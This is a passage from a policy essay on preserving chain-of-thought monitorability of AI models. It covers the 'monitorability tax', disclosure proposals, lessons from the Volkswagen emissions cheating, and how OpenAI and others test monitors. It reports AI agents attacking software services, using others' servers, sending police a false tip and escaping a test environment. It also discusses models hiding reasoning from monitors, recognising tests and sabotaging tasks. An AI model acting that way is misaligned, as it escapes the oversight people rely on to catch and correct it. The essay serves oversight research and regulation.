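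The Frontier Model Forum wants the industry to develop standard tests that score the clarity, coherence and faithfulness of each model's chain of thought. These scores would make companies easier to compare, but they would measure qualities of the text rather than how much a monitor detects.

### The monitorability tax

*Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, by Delaney, Guest and Araujo, describes a coordination problem in which companies could let monitorability decline even if they all wanted to keep it. A model that reasons in activations might cost less to run than one that reasons in words and perform about as well. Everyone might be better off if all developers kept readable reasoning, but a developer that was the only one to keep it could lose customers to its competitors.

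Delaney and colleagues call the cost to a developer of preserving monitorability the "monitorability tax", and weigh it against the benefit to society. They consider voluntary agreements between companies, domestic policy and international agreements, and sketch ways to verify compliance with each. The size of the tax affects which of these could work. If it is small, a company gains little by breaking a voluntary agreement, so such an agreement might hold. If it is large, companies have more reason to cheat, and a purely domestic law could put a country's own developers at a disadvantage.

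Nobody knows how large the tax will be. *On keeping chains of thought monitorable*, a forum post by one of the paper's three writers, describes an informal survey of technically minded AI safety people. The median respondent expected neuralese to be about ten times as efficient by the time AI reaches general human-level ability, but the answers varied hugely. The post's writer guesses that neuralese will probably prevail if it is more than about three times as efficient. Both figures are speculative, since nobody can measure the tax until a less readable design outperforms the best readable ones. The writer was undecided about the whole effort and thought there was a real risk that it would backfire.

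OpenAI uses the same term more narrowly, for the extra computation it takes to replace a model with a smaller one that thinks for longer. Developers can already measure and provide that computation with the models they have. The tax that worries Delaney and colleagues is mostly the loss of a more efficient design, perhaps one that nobody has built yet.

An outcome requirement could reduce this larger tax. Suppose a model that keeps readable text costs three times as much to run as one that doesn't, and a tool for reading activations catches sabotage as well as reading the text does but adds only 20% to the cost of the cheaper design. An outcome requirement would let the developer pay that 20%, plus the cost of testing the tool, instead of the tripled cost it would pay under an architecture limit that ruled out the cheaper design. If no tool worked well enough, the developer would have to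 keep the text under either rule. An outcome requirement would also give developers under competitive pressure a reason to try to get a poor tool through the test, since passing could save them a great deal.

Delaney and colleagues recommend three steps that they consider worthwhile whatever the size of the tax. Developers should publish monitorability results in their system cards. Governments should build the means to verify compliance before they need them. Outside researchers should look for ways to monitor and control the next generation of architectures, in case efforts to preserve the current ones fail. An outcome requirement would depend on all three, especially the last, because without other ways to monitor a model, developers would in practice have to keep its reasoning in readable text.

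### Proposals for comparable disclosures

Davies and Bearman want companies to report a fixed set of indicators, so that outsiders can see whether monitorability is declining and each developer can see whether its competitors are preserving it. In a workshop version from July 2026, also called *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Oliver Guest proposed giving third parties access to chains of thought and publishing four indicators:

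- naturalness, or whether the reasoning is in language a human can follow;
- faithfulness to the computation behind the answer;
- detection, measured by the share of harmful behaviour that gets past the monitoring system;
- uplift, or how much better a monitor performs with the chain of thought than with the model's actions alone.

The November version counts access as a fifth indicator and extends it to details of the model's architecture. Without those details, an outsider with full access to the reasoning text might not notice that a model had started to do more of its reasoning outside that text. A looped transformer, for example, can keep writing a chain of thought while depending on it less. Davies and Bearman also changed the measure of naturalness. The earlier version would have counted the share of reasoning tokens in a human language, so a nonsensical string of English words would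 have scored well. The new version scores how easily a human can follow the reasoning.

The indicators were chosen from 21 candidates, scored on how informative each would be, whether the technology was ready, and how easily developers could report it and outsiders check it. The study also audited what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already disclosed. In both versions, no company reported every indicator, but each indicator was reported by at least one company. A complete report therefore looks feasible, although the companies may not have measured the same things in the same way.

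Companies have reasons to resist sharing raw chains of thought. Rivals could train their own models on them, and the text sometimes contains dangerous information, so Davies and Bearman would limit access to qualified third parties. They recommend that evaluators working inside the companies or an independent verification organisation repeat the audit with deeper access than public documents allow.

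The proposal deliberately leaves the choice of tests open, so that developers can use the best ones and have less opportunity to game a fixed set. This makes sense for disclosure, but Davies and Bearman themselves complain that companies are hard to compare without standard methods. A regulator couldn't turn the indicators into an outcome requirement just by setting a pass mark for each. If one developer reported that 3% of harmful behaviour evaded its monitor and another reported 6%, the difference might only mean that the second had used harder tests.

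Most of the indicators also assume that the evidence is in the text. A developer that replaced text with an excellent activation monitor would have nothing to report on naturalness, faithfulness or uplift from a chain of thought. Only detection would still apply easily, provided that it covered the whole monitoring system. Davies and Bearman accept that other methods might one day provide similar insight into a model's reasoning. A disclosure duty meant to last until then would also need to record how well those methods worked.

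### Redwood's proposal to report earlier

Redwood Research wants companies to report earlier, while they are still developing a new architecture. All three parts of its proposal cover internal research models near the frontier.

In the first part, companies would regularly report how far their designs allow latent reasoning, or let agents communicate through internal states that people can't read. Redwood suggests opaque serial depth as a basic measure. Companies could also report how quickly their models improve at doing tasks without a chain of thought, compared with how quickly they improve overall. If a new design made models improve unusually fast at doing tasks without a chain of thought, that would be a warning sign. Third parties would verify the reports, possibly without seeing the confidential designs. Redwood thinks interviews with employees could be enough, if employees could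 also report false claims to the verifier.

In the second part, companies would share their evidence about monitorability, ideally including tests in which they try to make a model hide its reasoning. Outside experts would see the unredacted results, check whether the company had described them accurately, run their own experiments and publish their findings, with trade secrets removed. They might do this every six months, and again when a new design greatly increased a model's capacity for latent reasoning.

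The third part comes closest to an outcome requirement. Each company would publish a policy on architectures that could greatly increase latent reasoning. The policy would explain how the company identifies these architectures, what test results would persuade it that a particular design had not reduced monitorability, and how it weighs performance against monitorability. Redwood also wants companies to disclose roughly how much of their research effort goes into such designs.

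A company would thus have to write down its own standard before it was under pressure to release a particular model. Outsiders could then criticise a weak standard or notice when the company broke it. But a company whose policy openly accepted a large loss of monitorability for a modest gain in performance could build a model that made that trade and still comply fully with the proposal.

### Accountability as a separate reason to keep text

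O'Keefe and Winter want more than disclosure. They want the formal agreement mentioned earlier on a minimum level of chain-of-thought monitorability, which would be an outcome requirement limited to one kind of evidence. Winter directs the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) and advised the European AI Office on the Code of Practice, according to LawAI's annual report for 2025.

O'Keefe and Winter's essay begins with the Hugging Face attack and several similar incidents. In May, OpenAI agents attacked the software service RubyGems. Anthropic's agents used security flaws to operate servers belonging to others, and sent the police a false tip. Google's Gemini escaped from another organisation's test environment and broke into several companies. They argue that unmonitorable AI undermines accountability, and that capabilities must not advance at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise AI systems.

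Accountability may give developers a reason to keep readable text even when another monitor detects just as much. A detection system only has to raise an alarm in time for someone to stop the model. After an incident, investigators, courts and victims also need to find out what happened and whether the company should have prevented it. A judge can read a sentence in which an agent plans to break into a server and hear arguments about what it meant. If the only evidence is a pattern of activations, the judge has to rely on experts, who may disagree about whether their tools work. A rule that sets only a detection rate would therefore keep reasoning useful for warnings, but not necessarily as evidence.

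## How have rules that set a result and leave the means open worked in other fields?

Exhaust limits, building codes and crash tests often set a result and let firms decide how to reach it. Such rules depend on someone measuring the result in ordinary use. When regulators have relied only on a test that firms could prepare for, firms have sometimes passed it without achieving the intended result in ordinary use, as Volkswagen did with diesel emissions tests.

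### Design, performance and management rules

Much of the theory comes from Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, and his co-authors. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts rules by the stage of a firm's work they regulate. A design standard governs how the firm acts, for example by requiring a particular filter. A performance standard governs the firm's output, such as the amount of pollution leaving a chimney. A management-based rule governs planning by requiring the firm to study its own risks and write procedures for dealing with them.

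So a limit on architecture is a design standard, and a required outcome is a performance standard. Coglianese and Lazer count a disclosure requirement as a simple form of management-based rule if it is meant to change what firms do and not just to inform the public.

The best kind of rule depends on what the government can find out at reasonable cost. If firms are similar and their technology is stable, officials can pick a good method and require it everywhere. If officials can measure the result, or something closely correlated with it, a performance standard is usually cheaper, because firms know their own operations better and can look for the cheapest way to comply. Coglianese and Lazer see the strongest case for management-based rules where officials can do neither. In meat processing, one of their examples, inspectors couldn't detect microbes by looking at and smelling carcasses, so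 in 1996 the US government told firms to find the points in their own process where they could stop contamination, set a limit for each and keep records.

The case for a design standard is weaker in AI because developers' designs vary and change quickly, and developers know far more about their models than officials do. A performance standard, however, requires regulators to measure results, and it is less clear that they could. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, argue for management-based rules on the grounds that the AI outputs people worry about are often too numerous, too hard to define or practically impossible for an outside regulator to monitor. But their argument covers all of AI, from social media feeds to driverless cars, and they accept performance tests for narrow, well-defined uses. Sabotage by a coding agent is a narrower target than AI harm in general,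 although the model behind the agent may have many other uses.

Management-based rules can have their own weaknesses. Massachusetts requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to plan how to use less, but it keeps the plans confidential and doesn't require anyone to carry them out. Even so, Coglianese and Crum cite evidence that toxic air pollution fell in states with planning laws, so requiring plans may help even when the rule doesn't set a required result.

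Some results are also hard to measure directly, according to *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2003), which summarises a Harvard workshop of regulators and researchers. An instrument in a chimney can measure emissions continuously, but regulators have to rely on predictions to judge the risk of rare disasters such as nuclear meltdowns. One participant worried about "legitimate self-delusion", in which firms interpret their models and data so that their plans look safe.

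Serious sabotage by an AI system should also be rare, so a regulator would have to judge monitors mainly by staged attempts. The 97% detection rate in the Heron example was measured on staged attempts, so it is only a prediction of the rate for real ones. That prediction could be badly wrong if real sabotage looked different from the staged attempts, and a developer that had chosen those attempts itself might not notice.

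Several participants thought performance standards were probably better than design standards in most situations. But Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead looked for systematic studies comparing the effects of the two kinds of standard and found none.

### Volkswagen and the emissions test

Diesel engines tend to emit more nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, than petrol engines. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limited these emissions and left the method to carmakers. They could, for instance, spray a urea solution into the exhaust to break the gases down, or fit a trap that absorbed them. AEI, a think tank, explains in a commentary that the engine has to burn extra fuel to clear such a trap, which reduces fuel economy and performance. A carmaker that cleaned its exhaust only during the test could therefore sell a more attractive car.

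The EPA's test measured tailpipe emissions while the car ran in a laboratory. Volkswagen programmed its cars' computers to recognise the test from signals such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is running on rollers. During the test, the engine kept emissions within the limit. On the road, it switched to a mode that gave more power and better fuel economy but raised emissions to as much as about 40 times the limit. Coglianese and Nash write in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation* that the deception lasted nearly seven years.

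Volkswagen's cheating came to light almost by accident. The International Council on Clean Transportation, an environmental group, knew of studies suggesting that diesel cars polluted more on the road than in the laboratory, and more in Europe than in the United States. According to *How Could Volkswagen's Top Engineers Not Have Known?*, the group wanted to learn how carmakers met the tougher American limits so that European buyers could benefit too. It commissioned West Virginia University to test some cars. In the Regulatory Review essay *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, Coglianese calls it shocking that discovery took so long and depended on a small non-profit paying for road tests of two Volkswagens.

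The EPA had already accused makers of heavy truck engines of the same trick. In the 1990s, truck engines had to pass a laboratory test that measured emissions at more than a dozen combinations of speed and torque and averaged the results. The engines passed, but after some time on the open road their computers allegedly adjusted the fuel mix to make the engines more responsive, which increased emissions. Coglianese and Nash report that this released more than a million excess tons of nitrogen oxides, which may have contributed to over 4,100 early deaths. The EPA sued in 1998 and the manufacturers agreed to pay $83 million, though they disputed that they had broken the rules.

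American law already banned "defeat devices", roughly, controls that make emission equipment less effective in normal driving. The ban made Volkswagen's conduct illegal, but detecting that conduct required measurements from the road. Coglianese and Nash (2017), in *The Law of the Test*, conclude that the flexibility of performance standards practically invites firms to find ways of passing the test that defeat its purpose. They want regulators to keep looking for such tactics after the rule is in place.

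Regulators responded to both scandals by measuring more widely. One truck settlement (EPA, 2013) included limits on emissions outside the standard test points, a programme for testing engines in use and a compliance auditor. After the Volkswagen scandal, the EPA told carmakers that it might test any car under normal driving conditions beyond those in the standard tests, and from 2017 the European Union required road tests with portable equipment for new models. Road conditions vary, so these tests need some tolerance, but the tolerance can greatly weaken the rule. *Truck Loopholes 101*, by the advocacy group the Union of Concerned Scientists, criticises an EPA proposal that would have multiplied the laboratory limit by 1.5 for trucks in use and then added further allowances.

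In the Volkswagen case, the manufacturers knew more about engines than the EPA did, and instruments could measure the pollutant accurately. But the laboratory results did not predict emissions on the road, because the software could distinguish a test from normal driving.

A portable analyser can measure a car's nitrogen oxides on a motorway whatever the car's software does, but no comparable instrument exists for a model's dangerous intent. If a monitor raises no alarm during a month of real use, the model may have attempted nothing, or the monitor may have missed an attempt. Outsiders would also struggle to repeat what the university did, because they can get hold of a car but not a company's internal research model. And a model may learn to recognise a test without any engineer programming it to do so.

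The ban on defeat devices is easier to apply to AI, and the "in practice" condition in Hubinger's proposal already has much the same effect. A regulator would still have to check what the lab runs in normal operation.

Firms can also pass a test without cheating and still miss its purpose. Early American airbags passed a crash test that used a dummy the size of an average man, but they killed children and smaller adults in otherwise minor accidents. Regulators now require tests with dummies of different sizes. In the same way, a developer could build a monitor that works only on the kinds of sabotage in the regulator's test.

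### Reasons for refusing credit

When American lenders refuse a credit application, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require them to give the applicant the specific, principal reasons, either in the refusal itself or on request. This duty applies whether a loan officer, a points system or a machine-learning model made the decision.

In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, took the position that a lender could not use a model to make decisions if it couldn't give accurate reasons for them, however complex the model was. A further CFPB circular (2023) dealt with the agency's own sample forms, which contain a checklist of common reasons. In the CFPB's view, if a model marked an applicant down because of her profession, for example, the lender could not tick "insufficient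 income" just because profession wasn't on the list.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with many of its other guidance documents (CFPB, 2025; CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, the agency believed it should reinstate even lawful guidance only if that guidance was needed to reduce compliance burdens.

The withdrawal did not amend the Act or Regulation B, because an agency can't change either by withdrawing its advice. Another law firm's note, Venable's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025), suggested that companies document how their policies fit the law itself, and predicted that state and federal enforcement and private lawsuits would continue. A court could still decide that a lender may not use a model it can't explain, but the federal agency's guidance that read the law this way is no longer in effect.

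The credit rule meets the measurement condition only in part. An examiner can easily check whether a lender gave reasons, but may find it hard to check whether they were the real ones. If a points system takes off 40 points for a short credit history and 25 for high card balances, the short history is plainly the main reason for a refusal. But a machine-learning model might lower an applicant's score for a short history only when the applicant also has high balances and a recent change of address. The share of the refusal due to each factor then depends on how the lender divides up the combined effect. Two reasonable methods may rank the factors differently, and the lender could choose the one that gives less awkward reasons to put in the refusal letter.

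This resembles the dispute over whether a chain of thought is faithful, but a lender's examiner has some advantages. A refusal is a recorded event, so everybody knows which decisions need explaining, whereas no comparable event marks when an AI agent forms a harmful plan. The examiner can also change one entry in the application and rerun the model to see whether the result changes. Finally, a lender's explanation comes from the company, while a chain of thought comes from the model under suspicion.

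A drafter could still borrow the 2022 circular's burden of proof. A lender that couldn't explain its model had to stop using it, and the applicant didn't have to show that the model was unfair. An AI rule could likewise bar a developer from deploying a model until the developer had shown that its monitoring worked. The drafter should put that burden in the statute or a binding regulation, since the CFPB's version lasted less than three years.

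### Why naming a method can freeze it

If a law requires a particular technology, firms have little reason to look for a better one, because using the better one wouldn't satisfy the law. Coglianese and Lazer note, for example, that firms required to invest in a particular device for cleaning up emissions may come to rely on it and neglect manufacturing changes that would reduce their use of toxic chemicals. Even if the device was a good choice when the government adopted the rule, the rule can discourage firms from switching to something better later.

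A law that required readable reasoning could lock AI monitoring into one method in the same way. Developers would have less reason to pay for research on reading activations if even an excellent tool wouldn't exempt them from the text requirement. If models' written reasoning kept becoming less informative, as OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra, the law would also hold developers to a method that was getting worse. An article in *Regulation* (2015), a Cato Institute magazine, adds that such lock-in is worse with proprietary technology, because the law shuts out competitors and traps customers. That objection doesn't apply to written reasoning, which no company owns, but it would apply to a law that required one firm's interpretability tool.

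Removing a method from the law later can be difficult too. One participant at the Harvard workshop said that adding performance standards to an existing regulatory system was like changing a skyscraper's design after it was built. A text requirement meant to be temporary might therefore remain long after it stopped being useful.

This is a strong argument against a permanent text requirement, but it is weaker as long as no better method exists for the requirement to exclude. The Frontier Model Forum judged that none did. Workshop participants also accepted that design standards might be preferable when the risk is high and existing technologies work well. Reading chains of thought, however, works well only for some tasks and models.

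Regulators in other fields often combine setting a result with naming a method. The US Federal Railroad Administration requires train cars to be designed so that parts of the car absorb the force of a crash, and it also sets how much they must absorb. Other rules name a method but include an equivalency clause, which lets a firm use something else if it can show comparable performance. The European Code's security appendix and the third Heron clause both work this way.

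An equivalency clause and a performance standard both need a measurement, but they differ when the result is inconclusive. Under a pure performance standard, a developer could drop the text and then argue that the doubtful result was good enough, while an equivalency clause would require it to keep the text until it had better evidence.

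## How is monitorability measured?

Researchers can measure monitorability directly by setting up situations where they know what a model did, then counting how often a monitor identifies it correctly. They can also measure factors likely to affect monitorability: how readable and complete the chain of thought is, how well the model can control that text, and how much it can do without writing any. An outcome requirement would need the direct tests, because the other measures are of little use for judging how well anyone can monitor a model that writes no chain of thought. It would also need more than one metric, since a monitor can score well on one and still raise a thousand false alarms for every real one.

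### Tests with a known answer

Testers need to know the right answers to score a monitor's predictions, but there is no record of, for example, whether a hint influenced a model. Guan and colleagues work around this problem in a framework that OpenAI published in December 2025. They use three types of evaluation: intervention, process and outcome-property. OpenAI counts 13 evaluations, with 24 test environments.

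In an intervention evaluation, testers change one thing in the prompt and see whether the model's behaviour changes. For example, they add to a multiple-choice question that a Stanford professor has indicated the answer is D, then run the question many times with and without this hint. If the model picks D much more often with the hint, the hint must have caused the increase, so a good monitor should find signs of its influence. The testers tell the monitor that every run included the hint, even when it didn't, so the monitor can rely only on what the model produced. Guan and colleagues consider such hints unrealistic and also use more natural changes, such as adding a patient's own diagnosis to a list of symptoms.

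A process evaluation uses problems with only a few known solution methods. In one, the model has to work out the speed of a muon, a short-lived particle, from its average lifetime and the 1,000 metres it travels before it decays. Experts listed three methods: using the Lorentz factor, using the invariance of the spacetime interval, and combining time dilation with hyperbolic identities. The answer is hard to guess, so a model that gets it right almost certainly used one of these methods. The monitor succeeds if it finds all the theorems for at least one method. However, the experts may have missed a method, and a future model might invent one.

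In an outcome-property evaluation, testers can tell from the model's output whether it misbehaved. In one environment, the model gets questions about charts that the testers have removed. An honest model admits that it can't see the chart instead of answering as if it could. A separate model labels the final answers, and the monitor has to predict those labels. In another environment, the model receives a copy of OpenAI's code, with instructions to do a realistic task and a malicious one. The monitor doesn't see the malicious instruction and has to look for signs of sabotage. The suite also includes 14 environments from SHADE-Arena, a set of exercises that Hubinger's proposed tests resemble.

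Failed attempts made sabotage hard to label. The monitors often flagged a model that attempted the malicious task but failed, and the original labels counted these flags as false alarms. Guan and colleagues removed some of the ambiguous cases as a short-term fix. A regulator would have to decide in advance whether a failed attempt counts as sabotage, because that decision can change both the detection rate and the false alarm rate.

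### Turning the results into a score

OpenAI's metric multiplies two rates:

*score = (share of real cases that the monitor flags) × (share of innocent cases that it leaves alone)*

Statisticians call these rates sensitivity and specificity, and the paper calls their product g-mean². A monitor that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, and one that flips a coin scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. One that catches 95% of real cases and flags 1% of innocent ones scores 0.95 × 0.99 ≈ 0.94.

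The researchers chose this metric because models misbehave at different rates. Suppose a monitor catches 99% of cheating runs and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. If a model cheats in 500 of 1,000 runs, the monitor raises about 495 correct alarms and 5 false ones. If another model cheats in only 10 of 1,000 runs, the same monitor raises about 10 correct alarms and 10 false ones. A common metric called F1 depends partly on the share of alarms that are correct, so it would make the second model look much less monitorable, even though the monitor distinguishes cheating runs from honest ones equally well for both models. Multiplying the share of cheating runs caught by the share of honest runs left unflagged gives about 0.98 for both.

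Intervention tests need an adjustment because, as *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) also notes, testers generally can't identify which answers the hint caused. In the paper's example, a model without the hint guesses D 25% of the time. With the hint, it follows the hint 80% of the time and guesses the other 20% of the time, so it picks D 85% of the time. The hint caused 80 of every 85 D answers. But the testers see only the rise from 25% to 85%, which proves that the hint caused at least 60 of every 85, or 71%. They give the monitor full marks for sensitivity if it flags at least 71% of the D answers, so a monitor could miss 20 of the 80 answers the hint caused and still get full marks.

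This leniency shrinks when the model rarely gives the hinted answer without the hint, so Guan and colleagues recommend open-ended questions over multiple choice. They calculate specificity separately for runs with and without the hint, then take the geometric mean of the two rates. Otherwise a monitor could score well just by not flagging the runs without the hint, which tend to be easier.

Process tests have no reliable negative cases, because a model that gets the muon's speed wrong may have used the right theorem and made an arithmetic error. The researchers therefore set specificity to 1 and score only sensitivity, so a monitor that reported every theorem in every case would get a perfect score. They guard against this with a separate set of examples, written by hand, in which the correct response is not to flag.

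Other researchers use similar scores that mean different things. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, use a score from a test suite called MonitorBench. It has much the same adjustment for hints but no term for false alarms, so a monitor that flagged every answer would score 100%. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) uses OpenAI's formula but treats monitorability as a property of the model that doesn't depend on the monitor's abilities, even though its scores come from particular monitors. A regulator comparing two companies' scores would therefore need to know both the formula and the monitor used for each.

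The method does transfer between companies. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes another developer using OpenAI's publicly released intervention and process tests to compare its own model, Beam, with an open model of similar size. The developer sampled 30 responses to each prompt with the intervention and 30 without. Following OpenAI's procedure, it used one set of responses to choose the prompts where the intervention had an effect and another to calculate the scores. Using the same responses for both would have favoured prompts where the effect looked large by chance.

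### What OpenAI's tests found

In almost every setting, monitors did better when they could read the chain of thought than when they saw only actions and final answers. Guan and colleagues treat the action-only score as an estimate of the monitorability that would remain if developers lost the chain of thought entirely, for example by adopting neuralese. They found this monitorability generally quite low and doubted that it would be enough for using future systems safely, unless monitors become far more capable. An interpretability tool offered as a substitute for text would have to make up the difference between the two scores.

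Rankings can also depend on what the monitor sees. Among the models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the least monitorable from its chain of thought but relatively monitorable from its actions alone. A rule that scored only the chain of thought would therefore rank some models differently from one that scored the whole monitoring system.

Longer reasoning makes a model easier to monitor only if the misbehaviour needs some thought. In the chart test, some real misbehaviour escaped the monitor, probably because a model doesn't need to reason in order to pretend it has seen a chart. In the other outcome-property tests, the only missed cases the researchers found seemed to result from wrong labels. OpenAI also reported very low monitorability in a test of whether models flatter users by agreeing with their moral judgments.

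Guan and colleagues examined two large reinforcement learning runs, on early versions of o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max, and found that neither materially reduced monitorability. The average score rose at first and then stayed fairly steady, apart from a considerable dip midway through the Codex run. The score largely rose and fell with how much the models wrote. Two runs are too few to show that larger runs would have the same result.

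To check that the evaluations could detect a loss of monitorability, the researchers also deliberately caused one. They rewarded one model for making its chain of thought useless for predicting its actions. Its reasoning shrank, sometimes to a single filler word such as "Weasel", and its scores fell sharply. They trained another model not to mention three particular topics, including cheating on tests. Its score fell slightly in only one of the 13 evaluations, perhaps because those topics seldom came up in training. A narrow loss like this would barely affect the average, so a rule that set only a minimum average score could miss it.

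All the monitors in these tests were OpenAI models, which may have made OpenAI's other models look more monitorable than they are. OpenAI also warns that the tests may be unrealistic and that models may increasingly recognise them as tests.

### Grading the text

Tests like these need a great deal of computation. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) proposes a check that needs less and that developers can run on chains of thought they already have. A language model grades each chain from 0 to 4 on legibility and coverage. Legibility is whether the person who asked the question could follow the reasoning unaided. Coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning that person would need to reach the model's answer.

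A chain of thought can score well on legibility and badly on coverage, or the reverse. Suppose someone asks in English for the longest side of a right triangle whose other sides are 3 and 4. If the model writes only that it must compute the square root of 25, it gets 4 for legibility but 2 for coverage, because it never explains where the 25 came from. If it writes a complete derivation in German, it gets 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage.

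The grader passed some basic checks. Its legibility scores fell when the researchers encoded the text or translated it into an invented language, and its coverage scores fell when they deleted important steps. They then graded five models from 2025 on hard problems, counting only correct answers. Legibility ranged from about 97% to 99.9% of the maximum and coverage from about 95% to 99%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the grader, also had the best coverage, but the results were similar with another Gemini model as the grader.

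These scores leave out most of what a regulator would want to know about sabotage. They don't measure faithfulness or test whether a model would deliberately hide something. They exclude easy tasks, and they exclude wrong answers because a confused model writes worse reasoning. A model could score nearly 100% on mathematics and still write misleading reasoning on a task it was sabotaging. Emmons and colleagues describe the scores as a measure of how monitorable a model is by default, to be used alongside tests of models that try to evade the monitor.

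The grading rules have loopholes too. If a model says it guessed the answer to a multiple-choice question, it gets full marks for coverage, even if it worked the answer out silently. The researchers accept this because they want few false warnings, and they suggest checking that such claims are rare. The score also depends on the grader, since a very capable grader may not notice that a step is missing. The researchers advise developers not to train models to score well, because training could raise the scores without keeping the reasoning informative.

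### Controllability

Chain-of-thought controllability is a model's ability to control what it writes while reasoning. OpenAI measures it because a model with good control might be able to keep incriminating thoughts out of the text. In March 2026, OpenAI released a suite of more than 13,000 tasks, each combining an ordinary test problem with an instruction about the reasoning. The model might have to use only lowercase letters, avoid certain words or end every sentence with a given word. The score is the share of chains of thought that follow the instruction.

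Across 13 models, the scores ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. Models often noticed in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction but kept breaking it. Larger models had somewhat more control, and models that reasoned for longer had less. The decline during post-training could be steep, with the score falling by more than a factor of ten in one reinforcement learning run. These results no longer describe the strongest models, as Forkast reports a score of 60.9% for GPT-6 Astra.

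OpenAI treats a low controllability score as good. *ReasonIF* (2025) tests much the same ability but treats a high score as good, on the grounds that a model whose reasoning follows the user's instructions is more transparent and safer. A regulator who wanted to include controllability in a rule would first have to decide whether a high or low score is better.

The evidence doesn't settle how controllability relates to monitorability. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis, 2026) compared the two across 12 models, using some of OpenAI's tests. It separated instructions to leave something out of the reasoning from instructions to add something or change the style. In a physics process test, models that were better at leaving out a given word tended to be less monitorable, with a rank correlation of −0.55 on a scale from −1 to 1. But models that were better at adding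 things or changing style tended to be more monitorable, with correlations from 0.29 to 0.74. Other tests showed weak or mixed relationships. The correlations are only suggestive, because there were so few models and nearly all of them scored very high or very low on several tests.

A low score may also simply reflect how a model habitually starts its reasoning. Many of the instructions apply from the first word, and two of the models Van Deventer and colleagues studied began almost every chain of thought with "Okay". A model that can't break this habit immediately fails an instruction to write in capitals, but it might still be able to omit an incriminating detail 500 words later. The researchers therefore recommend reporting separately how well models can leave things out, and checking whether any of these scores predict deliberate concealment, which their experiments did not test.

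### What a model can do without writing

Researchers can also tell a model to answer immediately, without a chain of thought, and see which problems it still solves. If it fails every problem that needs several steps, it probably can't plan complicated sabotage silently either. If it solves long problems, developers have less reason to assume that a dangerous plan would have to appear in its chain of thought. Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) quotes the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who was extremely concerned that Astra appeared to solve hard competition mathematics this way.

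Testers can express the result as a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person. Testers collect tasks of different lengths, plot the model's success rate against length and fit an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% to near 0%. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. If a model that isn't allowed to write out its reasoning solves most two-minute problems and hardly any one-hour problems, its horizon might be around ten minutes.

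This works only if the tasks get hard enough for the model to fail. The forum post *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's time horizon without written reasoning at between eight minutes and an hour, but stresses that its tasks were too short for a reliable estimate. It partly compensates by adding imaginary longer tasks and assuming that Astra would fail them all. A reader objected in the comments that Astra might well pass about half of such tasks. Astra's success rate doesn't fall smoothly with task length, so in the reader's view it has no well-defined horizon. Astra seems very good at some kinds of unwritten reasoning and much weaker at others, and a single average would hide a strength in, say, planning cyberattacks.

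The measure shows what a model could do without writing out its reasoning, which may be more than it does in practice. A long horizon therefore weakens the argument that a dangerous plan *must* appear in the text, but it doesn't show that a monitor would miss one.

### Which measures would survive without text?

Suppose a developer built a model that wrote no reasoning at all and offered a tool for reading its activations. The measures would fare as follows:

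| Measure | What would happen if the model wrote no reasoning | Neutral as to means? |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome-property tests | Testers could still label the model's actions and see whether the tool predicted them | Yes |
| Intervention tests | Testers could still change the prompt and see whether the tool detected the influence | Yes |
| Process tests | The tool could look for theorems, provided the model used ones that people know | Mostly |
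| Legibility | The grader would have nothing to read | No |
| Coverage | The model would score 0, however good the tool was | No |
| Controllability | The model would have no text to control | No |
| Capability without written reasoning | The score would equal the model's ordinary capability | No |

The three kinds of OpenAI test mostly still work when the reasoning isn't in natural language, because testers can get the right answers without reading it, from the model's behaviour, the design of the experiment or a list of known solutions. Guan and colleagues designed the tests to work with any kind of evidence, including activations, and OpenAI suggests using them to compare interpretability tools. However, the tests are neutral only if the monitor may use such evidence. A version that shows the monitor only the chain of thought measures only how monitorable the text is. The result also depends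 on what the monitor is asked. MonitorBench's monitor judges whether the model explicitly mentions the hint and uses it, so a model that didn't mention the hint would fail even if a tool detected the hint's influence perfectly.

Controllability would give particularly odd results, because an empty chain of thought satisfies every instruction to leave a word out and fails every instruction to include one. The score would therefore depend on the mix of instructions in the test. A silent model's capability score would be meaningful, but anyone who counted a high score against the model would be assuming that nobody can monitor silent reasoning, which the developer is trying to disprove.

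A rule could still use the measures that depend on text. The third clause in the Heron example requires a model to write in "readable language" unless the monitoring system works without it, and a minimum legibility score would make that phrase testable. A rule could also require a developer to repeat its detection tests if silent capability rises suddenly. None of these measures can show that a model has met a required detection rate.

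### Why a single pass mark is not enough

A neutral test can still produce a misleading pass mark. Suppose a company's agents take 10 million actions in a month, of which 100 are dangerous. A monitor that detects 95% of dangerous actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones would catch 95 dangerous actions but also raise about 100,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 1,050 would be real. At five minutes per alarm, checking them all would take more than 8,000 hours a month.

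On OpenAI's metric, this monitor scores a respectable 0.94. The metric ignores how rare dangerous actions are, and this is what makes it useful for comparing models that misbehave at different rates. Someone who has to respond to the alarms can't ignore it. The scores also conceal large differences between monitors:

| Monitor | Detection | False alarm rate | Score | Caught | Missed | False alarms |
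|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 1% | 0.94 | 95 | 5 | about 100,000 |
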